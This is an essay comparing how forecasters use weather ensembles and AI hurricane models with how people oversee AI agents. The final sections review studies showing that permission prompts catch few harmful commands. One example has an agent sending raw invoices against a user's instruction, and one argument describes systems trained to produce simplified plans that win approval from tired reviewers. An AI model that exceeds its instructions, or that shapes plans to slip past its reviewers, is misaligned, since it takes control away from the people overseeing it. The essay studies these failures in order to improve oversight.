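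Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, describes how forecasters feel confident when the models agree and must still issue a forecast when the models disagree. Agreement can mislead forecasters if the models share an error.

The 75 mm example comes from Novak, Bright and Brennan (2008), in *Operational Forecaster Uncertainty Needs and Future Roles*. They surveyed managers at US forecast offices, most of them experienced forecasters, and 237 of 399 replied. Nearly all said their offices used more than one source of uncertainty information. Roughly half thought forecasters should alter an ensemble's output, while others preferred to concentrate on explaining it to users. Those who saw the ensemble as one piece of evidence among several were more willing to change its output than those who saw it as the finished forecast.

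One proposal was to pick the most probable member of the ensemble, but this is hard to do. In a 2001 trial, teams of forecasters showed little skill at judging which model runs would forecast thunderstorms well about a day ahead. A run can also be right for the wrong reasons, and the best member at noon may no longer be the best by six.

Throwing out bad members may be easier. Novak and colleagues cite a study in which US military forecasters improved typhoon track forecasts by discarding the models they judged to be wrong. But discarding members also makes the remaining forecasts agree more closely. If the members follow a bell curve, removing the most extreme 10% reduces the spread by about a fifth, whether or not those members were wrong. A forecaster who discards outliers should therefore be careful about treating agreement among the rest as a reason for confidence.

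Forecasters can also correct the model's picture of the weather directly. At the UK's Met Office, these corrections improved short-range forecasts about four times as often as they made them worse. So forecasters can improve on a model, at least when they can see a specific fault in it.

### Reasons to distrust the spread

The managers complained mainly that they couldn't get ensemble data on their own workstations and that the real weather too often fell outside the range of the members. Some doubted that a formal ensemble was better than comparing a few separate models. They had noticed that severe weather often matched only the most extreme members, or none at all.

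The records gave them some support. For more than 500 winter storms between 2004 and 2007, the main run of the leading American global model predicted storm positions 48 hours ahead more accurately than its ensemble average did. A simple average of two American models was more accurate still. This is a fair reason not to use the ensemble average as the forecast, but the ensemble could still have been useful for estimating uncertainty, since two models provide little information about how likely an unusual outcome is.

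A British study by Legg and Mylne found that the European ensemble usually gave only low probabilities before gales, heavy snow and flooding rain. They argued that this was to be expected, because severe weather requires several unusual things to happen together. Anyone who waits for the ensemble to give a 60% probability will therefore miss most such events. Human forecasters did much better than the ensemble at that level of confidence, so they apparently added information the ensemble lacked.

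Most managers also wanted to see individual members, at least some of the time, when dangerous weather threatened, so they could check how each member began and why the members diverged. In local offices, 62% expected to look at up to 10 members and 21% at up to 20. Staff at national centres seemed willing to look at more, but only seven of them replied. The local offices' answers may partly reflect their software, which at the time showed only 10 members of the main American ensemble.

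Looking at individual members can help a forecaster understand a probability, but ten members out of 50 are a small sample. If five of the 50 show a catastrophe, a random ten will include none of them about 31% of the time.

### Black boxes and favoured runs

In *Recommendations for Developing Useful and Usable Convection-Allowing Model Ensemble Information*, Demuth, Morss and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at how forecasters work with ensembles detailed enough to simulate individual thunderstorms. They watched more than 20 forecasters over 17 days at national centres and in trials of new forecasting tools, then interviewed 31 others from 12 local offices.

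Most of the forecasters believed that ensembles offered something a single run did not, but they still found many probability maps hard to use. Forecasters think about fronts, storms and layers of air, and a map giving a 40% chance of heavy rain shows none of these. They called such maps a "black box" because they couldn't easily see what data had been used or how the percentages were calculated. They also knew that models make mistakes, and processed probabilities made those mistakes harder to find.

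The researchers tried to help with a "combination" plot, with probability contours laid over the rainfall forecast by the ensemble's control run. Most of the forecasters liked it. Some said that seeing rain amounts under the contours gave them more confidence in the probabilities, and others said it made them notice risks away from the most likely area.

The plot could also encourage forecasters to go back to relying on a single run. One forecaster described the control run as more or less the ordinary single forecast, with probabilities on top. Another said people might rely heavily on it. A third objected to the whole idea, saying, "I don't care what members are showing what", because all of them were equally likely. These forecasters feared a mistake similar to that of the students who gave too much weight to a hurricane track that crossed an oil rig. Demuth and colleagues asked for opinions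 and didn't test decisions, so we don't know how strongly the control run's rain influenced forecasters' judgements.

Forecasters also liked maps of the average hour at which dangerous weather began across the members, because emergency managers constantly ask about timing. But the average can be misleading. If half the members have a storm arriving at 3 p.m. and half at 9 p.m., the map will show 6 p.m., when no member has a storm arriving. One or two forecasters also noticed that an early storm could hide a later one.

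Some forecasters judged confidence by comparing successive model runs. One said that when the models' output kept changing, "I do not even want to touch the forecast." Large jumps between runs are a reasonable warning sign, but stability is weaker evidence that a forecast is right, because a model with a persistent fault can produce the same wrong forecast every six hours.

### Does a probability chart improve warnings?

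In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues tested whether probabilities lead to better warnings, which interviews can't show. Their participants were ten atmospheric science students who had basic training in forecasting but were not working forecasters.

Each student made four forecasts for places around Puget Sound, using real weather data from past days, and decided when to post an advisory for winds above 20 knots. For two of the forecasts, they also had a chart of the probability of such winds, based on a 17-member ensemble. In an early trial, several participants ignored the chart and said it wasn't useful. The researchers therefore made the students write down the probabilities, so the results apply only to people who read the chart.

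The researchers expected the chart to produce more advisories, by drawing attention to small risks. Instead, students posted advisories 38% of the time with it and 45% without it. They measured how well the students told windy periods from calm ones with

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. The average d′ was 0.92 without the chart and 1.25 with it. For someone equally prone to misses and false alarms, this would mean being right about 68% of the time without the chart and 73% with it. The difference didn't quite reach statistical significance. The researchers also left out the 20% of cases in which students disagreed about what the chart showed, which probably made it look more useful than it would be in an office.

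The clearest pattern was at the extremes, where students posted too many advisories when the chance of high winds was below 10% and too few when it was above 90%. The chart reduced both tendencies. Posting more advisories above 90% is almost certainly an improvement, but posting fewer below 10% is less clearly one, because an advisory at 8% may be sensible if it does little harm and could prevent a drowning. Under the cost-loss rule, a forecaster should post advisories on either all occasions with an 8% chance or none of them, depending on the threshold, rather than on 8% of them.

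### Waiting for more certainty

Flood forecasters face a harder version of this choice, because an ensemble can give them a low probability of a flood many days ahead, when there is still time to do a lot about it. The European Flood Alert System sends national flood services alerts based on ensembles. For *The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use of ensemble predictions*, Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues (2013) visited 25 forecasting centres and interviewed 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policy makers in 17 countries.

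Forecasters generally welcomed the alerts as a "pre-alert" that made them watch the situation more closely. But in most cases, an alert alone did not lead to further preparations or an earlier warning for the public or emergency services.

Watching more closely can be a good response, because it takes little effort and forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer. But waiting makes sense only while the useful options remain open. If a town needs four days to put up its flood barriers, a near-certain forecast two days ahead comes too late. The town has to decide on the weaker evidence or do without the barriers. The study doesn't show how often such delays did harm.

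*Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2010) suggests why forecasters hold back. Flood forecasters across Europe understood the skill and limits of ensembles in different and sometimes contradictory ways, and many doubted that the people receiving the forecasts could use them properly. Forecasting services also differed in their attitudes to false alarms and in their views on who should take the blame for a bad forecast. More training might improve forecasters' understanding of ensembles but do little about blame, because a forecaster who fully understands a 20% chance of flooding may still keep quiet if a false alarm would damage their career.

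Blame can also push the other way. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a flood is q and publishes a probability p. If the penalty for a miss is k times as severe as the penalty for a false alarm, and both grow with the square of the error, the forecaster can expect a penalty of

$$k\,q\,(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2$$

which is smallest when

$$p = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}$$

With equal penalties (k = 1), forecasters do best to publish q, the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% does best to publish 43% if misses bring three times as much blame as false alarms, and about 8% if false alarms bring three times as much blame as misses. In both cases the forecaster has read the ensemble correctly but gives the public a poor idea of the risk. Real institutions don't apply a formula like this, so the numbers only illustrate how unequal blame can distort a forecast.

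Pappenberger and Stephens (2012), in *Visualizing probabilistic flood forecast information*, gave specialists in ensemble flood forecasting a case study and found no overall agreement on how to display the forecasts to one another or what essential information should go with them. These specialists both design and use the displays. They had sometimes resisted releasing uncertainty information to the public because they doubted non-experts would understand it. The road-salting experiments suggest this worry is often exaggerated.

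### Grand Forks and New York

Forecasters can also understand the uncertainty in a forecast but fail to communicate it. Before the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, forecasters knew that they were predicting a record flood and that the prediction was uncertain, but they gave the city only two numbers for the river's crest. The higher number was 49 feet, and the river crested at about 54.

Ken Vein, the city engineer, said just after the disaster that with proper notice "we could have protected the city to almost any elevation". That may be optimistic, but engineers building a flood defence need to know the expected error at least as much as the forecast. The Weather Service later introduced forecasts that give the probability of a river reaching each level.

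In January 2015, the Weather Service forecast 20 to 30 inches of snow for New York City, and officials closed the roads and shut the subway, the first time they had done so for snow. Central Park got just under 10 inches, while parts of Long Island got about two feet. The city was near the western edge of the heavy snow, so a modest change in the storm's track greatly changed how much fell there. Louis Uccellini, then the director of the Weather Service, said afterwards that the agency needed to communicate the uncertainty better.

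The forecast for New York included a range, but it was too narrow to cover what happened. A probability of much less snow would have given officials a better basis for deciding whether to close the subway. They might still have closed it, because that can be reasonable even if the worst snow has only a 40% chance of arriving. But they could have explained beforehand that they were protecting people against a risk and that the closure might prove unnecessary.

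Decision makers ask forecasters for information about uncertainty. In the survey by Novak and colleagues, 120 of the 164 managers who answered a question about such requests had received specific ones, mostly from people such as emergency managers and flood officials. Common requests were for the chance of some event, the forecaster's own confidence, and the worst case. Forecasters often answer in briefings, where a local official can ask what a number means.

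### When the machine has the better track record

In most of these studies, forecasters compared ensembles with their own judgement and with older models. Since 2025, hurricane forecasters have also had AI models that predict a storm's track better than the official forecast does.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that Google DeepMind's model had smaller average track errors than the National Hurricane Center across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific in 2026, up to 6 September. The advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead. This was the second year in a row that the model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times. On storm strength, the model roughly matched the official forecast, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did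 best.

In *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, a set of slides from the Hurricane Center, Cangialosi puts the typical track error at 30 to 40 miles per day of the forecast, or 150 to 200 miles (about 240 to 320 km) after five days. A 30% reduction would bring the five-day error down to between 105 and 140 miles.

The Center's staff have described the record differently. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. Cangialosi also calls it the best guidance for accuracy and consistency, beside a chart of Atlantic forecasts from 2001 to 2025. Most of those years came before the DeepMind model existed, and consistency is separate from accuracy. In 2026, the model's track errors were clearly smaller than the official forecast's.

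The forecasters see the model's output before issuing their own forecast, so this comparison isn't strictly between people and a machine. If they had copied its tracks, they would have matched its accuracy, which means their departures from it made the 2026 track forecasts worse on average.

Lowry's main answer is consistency. A model's track can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, but an evacuation can't be reversed that often. Forecasters therefore prefer to move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is a real trend, and the Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep the forecast consistent.

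In September 2026, for example, Hurricane Lowell passed close to the western Hawaiian islands. In the last three days its track shifted well to the east, suddenly threatening Kauaʻi and Niʻihau. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the error figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

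Whether moving gradually costs accuracy depends on how much of each jump is noise. Suppose the previous run's east-west position for a storm typically misses by 100 miles and the new run's by 90. The best weight to give the old run is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{new}^2 - \rho\,\sigma_{old}\,\sigma_{new}}{\sigma_{old}^2 + \sigma_{new}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{old}\,\sigma_{new}}$$

where the σ's are the typical errors and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.9, the typical jump between runs is about 44 miles and w is zero, so the forecaster should move all the way to the new position. If ρ is 0.6, the typical jump is about 85 miles. The old run then deserves 37% of the weight, and blending reduces the typical error from 90 miles to 84. Larger jumps, for the same accuracy, are a reason to move more slowly.

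The same calculation suggests that caution isn't the main reason the official forecast fell behind. A forecaster who gave the old run half the weight when it should have had none would raise the typical error from 90 miles to about 93, or 3%, which is much less than the 30% gap. It seems more likely that forecasters were also giving a lot of weight to less accurate models, although this example is too simple to confirm this.

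Forecasters have better grounds for departing from a model when they know where it is weak. Lowry reports that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple forecast based on past storms, although Cangialosi's slides rate AI models, including ECMWF's, as good for both track and strength. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applied only to the single run, not the ensemble, so in the 2026 season forecasters still had good reason to distrust an AI ensemble in which every member showed a weak storm.

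Hurricane Melissa shows why forecasters need to know each model separately. ECMWF's AI ensemble missed the storm's rapid strengthening altogether. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) reports that the company's model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead. The Center then predicted, for the first time, that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5. Its forecasters had spent months checking the model by then, and they also used physics-based models and aircraft measurements. One storm can't show whether the 80% was calibrated, but the forecasters were right to take it seriously.

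The forecasters also did well on other difficult storms in 2025. Cangialosi reports that the official Atlantic forecasts beat nearly all the models on cases of rapid intensification. He also shows the DeepMind forecast for Melissa and asks, "Is this enough information to make decisions from?" A town can't tell from a track and a wind speed how high the sea will rise or when to close a bridge, so forecasters would still have plenty to do even if they used the model's track unchanged.

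Worries about relying too heavily on models are much older than AI. *The Future of Humans*, an article by American forecasters and researchers, traces them to a 1977 paper by Snellman. Forecasters adopted the new models after testing them, although the models are harder to explain in physical terms than the old ones and so might have met the resistance that Demuth and colleagues found. Hogsett says that researchers are still working on why the models produce the answers they do. Their adoption suggests that a good record can partly make up for a missing explanation, but the evidence is mostly the Center's and Google's own accounts. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters about AI, but they finished in July 2023, before the Center began using these models.

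### Learning from the next day's weather

Someone who forecasts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day or so whether it fell. Joslyn and colleagues cite work by Murphy and Winkler in the 1970s showing that experienced forecasters could give reliable probabilities and ranges. They also cite a more recent study which found that forecasters predicted bad conditions too often when safety was at stake, so experience doesn't remove every bias.

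Feedback works best with a score that rewards honesty. A common one, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A lower score is better. The last term depends only on the weather, so the forecaster does best by making p equal to q. Exaggerating a risk to be safe, or playing it down to avoid a false alarm, makes the score worse.

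Forecasters need many forecasts to learn from such scores. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The difference is clearly distinguishable from luck (by two standard errors) only after about 84 such forecasts. A forecaster who says 30% twice a week will make that many in ten months, but one who gives a 30% chance of a major hurricane landfall twice a year would need 42 years.

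So forecasters can be well calibrated about rain and still have little idea how good their probabilities are for the worst storms. Pooling records from many offices helps, but only if the records separate dangerous weather from ordinary days. The managers in the 2007 survey asked for this separation because a model's average score over a season doesn't show much about how well it forecasts blizzards. A decade later, the forecasters Demuth and colleagues interviewed also wanted more objective records to compare with their own impressions of the models.

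Simulated cases are another way to get practice with rare events. The managers' largest training request was for a simulator that replays past weather on a forecaster's own screens, so that people could practise interpreting an ensemble and then explaining it to the public. A forecaster could work through a larger number of severe storms in a week of such training than in years on the job. But if every exercise ended in disaster, forecasters would learn to expect disasters too often, so the training would also need days when the ensemble looked just as alarming and no disaster followed.

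## What overseers of AI systems are shown, and how they read it

A weather forecaster who doubts an ensemble can look at its members, compare them with the radar and learn within days how accurate the forecast was. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files and sending messages, and the person approving its work usually has much less information. Often the screen shows only the next command and buttons to approve or reject it. Richer displays exist, but few include any estimate of what could go wrong or how likely it is.

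### From one command to a forecast

The simplest display is a prompt asking the user to allow one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Such prompts typically show the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

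People want to see what an AI agent will do before it does it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students who tried an agent were dissatisfied when it sent an email without showing it to them first.

A written plan shows the overseer more, because it lays out all the intended steps together. *Waypoint* (2026) tested a structured plan for coding agents with 16 people. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the structured plan than an ordinary one (an average rating of 3.88 against 3.38), and 15 of the 16 felt they understood it better, but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. A study this small could miss a modest gain in comprehension, but it gives some reason to worry that a good-looking plan makes people more willing to approve it without improving their understanding.

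A plan describes what the agent intends, which may not be what happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

A simulator can preview the effects of an AI's plan. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and then 246 m on Mars along routes planned by generative AI, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). R&D World reports that JPL first ran every route through a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Such a check can expose a bad route, but engineers would have to repeat it with different assumptions about the ground to estimate how often a route that looks good would fail.

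Many newer previews go to the agent rather than to a person. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a driving agent can propose up to four plans, and the simulator runs each one to the end of the day and returns its cost and lateness. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) similarly uses a learned model of the environment to predict what a software tool would return if the agent used it.

The fullest display is a forecast of outcomes with probabilities, and Perseverance is again an example. Its onboard planner, in use since October 2023 according to JPL (2025), adjusts the day's activities when one fails or ends early, so the ground team can't know the exact schedule in advance. A system called Copilot predicts and visualises how the rover will perform, allowing for uncertainty about how long activities take.

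Forecasts like this are still mostly a proposal for agents built on language models. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) suggests showing people simulated futures before they approve a step. In its example, an agent wants to book flights with a one-hour connection. The traveller would see that the connection carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight costs $50 more but avoids the risk, and that another option uses a different airport.

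These are alternative plans, each with its own summary. A weather-style ensemble would instead show many possible outcomes of one plan, such as the tight connection. Both are useful, but a row of different plans can look like an ensemble even though it contains only one simulated outcome for each plan.

### What people approve and what they miss

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in 100 were harmful. The share of harmful commands that people stop matters more than the approval rate.

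Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people refuse dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was about, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

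The drop is consistent with habituation, but the people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic published the figures to support making the automated check the default for many users, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment. Even so, the true catch rate could be much higher than 13.6% and these prompts still wouldn't be a reliable safeguard.

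Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the requests to approve single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That's plausible, but users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

Frequent approval also does not show that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that treated every approval as a preference could start asking less often just because people were tired.

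Better information seems to help overseers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

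Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

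People who were shown the consequence read, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. They weren't told whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. Stating the consequence added about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening.

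Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than in ordinary use. If one in 100 were harmful and people behaved as they did with the best display, they would correctly refuse about 8 of every 1,000 requests and mistakenly refuse about 140. People might well stop refusing after so many false alarms, but the 12-decision sessions were too short to show whether they would.

The display also depends on software that works out the consequence. In a separate test, this software missed about 11% of the violations, and an overseer would see no warning of those. The software can label a case "unknown" when the record is incomplete, which shows the overseer that something is missing, but it doesn't estimate probabilities.

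A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study cited by Hossain and colleagues, people checked an agent's record of its work. One design helped them find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

### Rules written in advance

If people tire of prompts, they could make some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

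One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user.

People who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went too far. People who set their own rules approved 67% of such actions when prompted about them. Part of that gap arises because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt, so the people who answered were more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of the actions that went too far still went ahead in this group when those the rules settled automatically are included.

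The rules settled little in advance, because 114 of the 140 were "ask". People may also have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. All three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users whether they felt in control would not have revealed the difference.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the call could do little harm. The experiment mainly measures whether people kept the assistant to its task, rather than whether they noticed danger.

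### Reading an AI system's doubts

In these studies, people judged actions without being told the probability of harm. Research on how people read uncertainty from AI systems mostly uses questions with known answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. They compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which the readers couldn't see.

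People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were rewritten to match the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people overestimated accuracy less and came closer to the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

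So some of the model's useful information about its uncertainty didn't reach the reader. An agent's plan could easily have the same problem, since readers may trust a plan more for being long and fluent, whatever its chance of success. But an agent might have much less information about how a plan will affect a company's servers than about whether its answer to a trivia question is right.

The wording of a hedge matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, along with an AI search tool's answers. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less inclined to agree with the AI and improved the accuracy of their own answers. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Like "likely" in a weather forecast, neither phrase gives the reader a number to weigh against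 the consequences of being wrong.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted others' incomes with help from a model. When they saw the model's confidence as a percentage, they relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the person can then find a better answer, which an overseer without the time or access to check may be unable to do.

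Another approach is to show a set of possible answers. For a blurred photograph, the system might list "wolf, husky, coyote" instead of just "wolf", and a longer list signals more doubt. A method called conformal prediction chooses the sets so that

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 0.9$$

where X is the photograph, C(X) is the set of labels shown and Y is the correct label. The 90% is an average over cases like those used to set up the method. As with the hurricane forecast ranges that failed for Otis, the sets may contain the right answer much less often for one difficult kind of case.

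In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The advantage depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that the sets were no better than simpler displays for easy images, and sometimes worse. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small.

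A set of labels is still quite different from a set of consequences. Each label is a possible description of one photograph, and only one is right. An agent's plan can lead to a sequence of events, and the overseer may care about their order, the worst case and whether anyone can undo the damage.

Robotics research has come closer to forecasting consequences, but it usually reduces the forecasts to a phrase before anyone sees them. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated each task 100 times. The operator saw only a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The label can't show whether the failures in those simulations were small delays or serious crashes.

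Short summaries of an AI system's confidence can help its overseers. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) reviews experiments in which people supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who received two kinds of report on the robot's confidence completed more deliveries than the other groups. They also trusted the robot slightly more, but the number of deliveries is better evidence that the reports were useful.

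### Many outcomes of one plan

No published study appears to have shown overseers several simulated outcomes of an AI agent's plan and measured whether this improved their decisions about it. The nearest precedent is a small exercise at JPL, described in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), which imagined a probe exploring Neptune and its moon Triton. The probe's onboard planner could change its own schedule, for instance to photograph a plume of gas. Because of the long signal delay, the team on Earth had to agree on goals and priorities beforehand.

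Six people, two of them from the research team, played the roles of scientists and engineers over three days, using mock-up screens. The screens summarised 10,000 simulated outcomes, grouping similar ones and listing them from most to least likely. A timeline overlaid the possible levels of battery charge and data storage, and participants could open individual cases to see what happened.

They used the summary to find outcomes that came close to the probe's limits, then opened specific cases to see why. This resembles what the American forecast managers wanted from ensemble members. One scientist said that moving between the two views gave hints about whether time or power was the problem, which could help a team change the plan.

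The probabilities also affected arguments over what to observe. The simulations gave a 2% chance of observing all three plumes of interest, but this appeared only in the detailed results. One scientist complained that the team could have spent a month arguing over which observation to drop before finding out that all three were possible. Showing the 2% earlier might have prevented such an argument, or it might have encouraged people to plan around a very unlikely outcome. Another scientist felt that a colleague's request had compromised an observation when the chance of making it fell from nearly 100% to 70%.

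With 10,000 runs, a figure of 2% summarizes the simulation to within about 0.3 percentage points, but that margin is a poor guide to the figure's accuracy for Triton. More runs would not have fixed this, because the figure also depends on how often plumes occur there, which nobody knows well, and on models that some of the scientists thought somewhat arbitrary.

The researchers found the results broadly favourable, but they had no comparison group and no right answers to score the decisions against. Participants also had to ask a facilitator to operate the screens. The exercise shows that specialists can discuss a plan using thousands of simulated outcomes. It is still unknown whether they would approve better plans that way, or whether someone without their training could do it.

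### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that make certain decisions about education or justice, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

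Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular display, but an overseer who read a 20% chance of losing the data as the loss of a fifth of it (a deterministic construal error) would not be interpreting the output correctly. A provider who shows probabilities therefore arguably has to find out how people read them. Providing a way to stop the system isn't enough either. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

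The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may not apply to many of the agents described here. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to run with little human involvement.

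### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that bad prompts are only part of the difficulty. An agent produces more material than anyone can review, and its users have to check it while doing their own work. They then come to rely on the agent and lose practice at the skills needed to catch its mistakes. This is a version of the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

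They add that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the system may learn to produce confident, simplified plans. Training would then give it something like an incentive to get approval.

Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention fades during a session, but it can't show that people lose skills over months. For the claim about skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other uses of AI and automation and on users' own accounts. The training loop is a plausible risk, but they infer it from related findings and don't demonstrate it in a working agent.

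They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Such fast change is a good reason not to count on people adapting, but it doesn't show that they won't.

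The second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people often don't read explanations closely and that no display can relieve the fatigue of a long shift, so they also want breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Hossain's results partly support both sides, since better displays cut harmful approvals by more than half but still left about a quarter.

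The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if those preferences come from people who aren't paying attention.

Anthropic's automated check examines routine actions so that people can save their attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Fewer prompts could make each one easier to take seriously, but they could also leave people with less practice, which would follow from Bainbridge's argument.

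Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, address the same problem by having the overseer do much of the work before the agent starts. The overseer sets rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask for help, then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. In their example, an agent handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. Approving each email would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while an occasional look at overall patterns would miss too much.

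Yan's results give reason to doubt this approach, because most people who could set rules in advance chose to be asked again later, and then approved most of what they saw. But those participants chose from three options for each of four broad categories, and their whole session took about 11 minutes. Baum and colleagues expect an overseer to write more detailed instructions and improve them after seeing the agent's mistakes, which Yan's participants had no chance to do.

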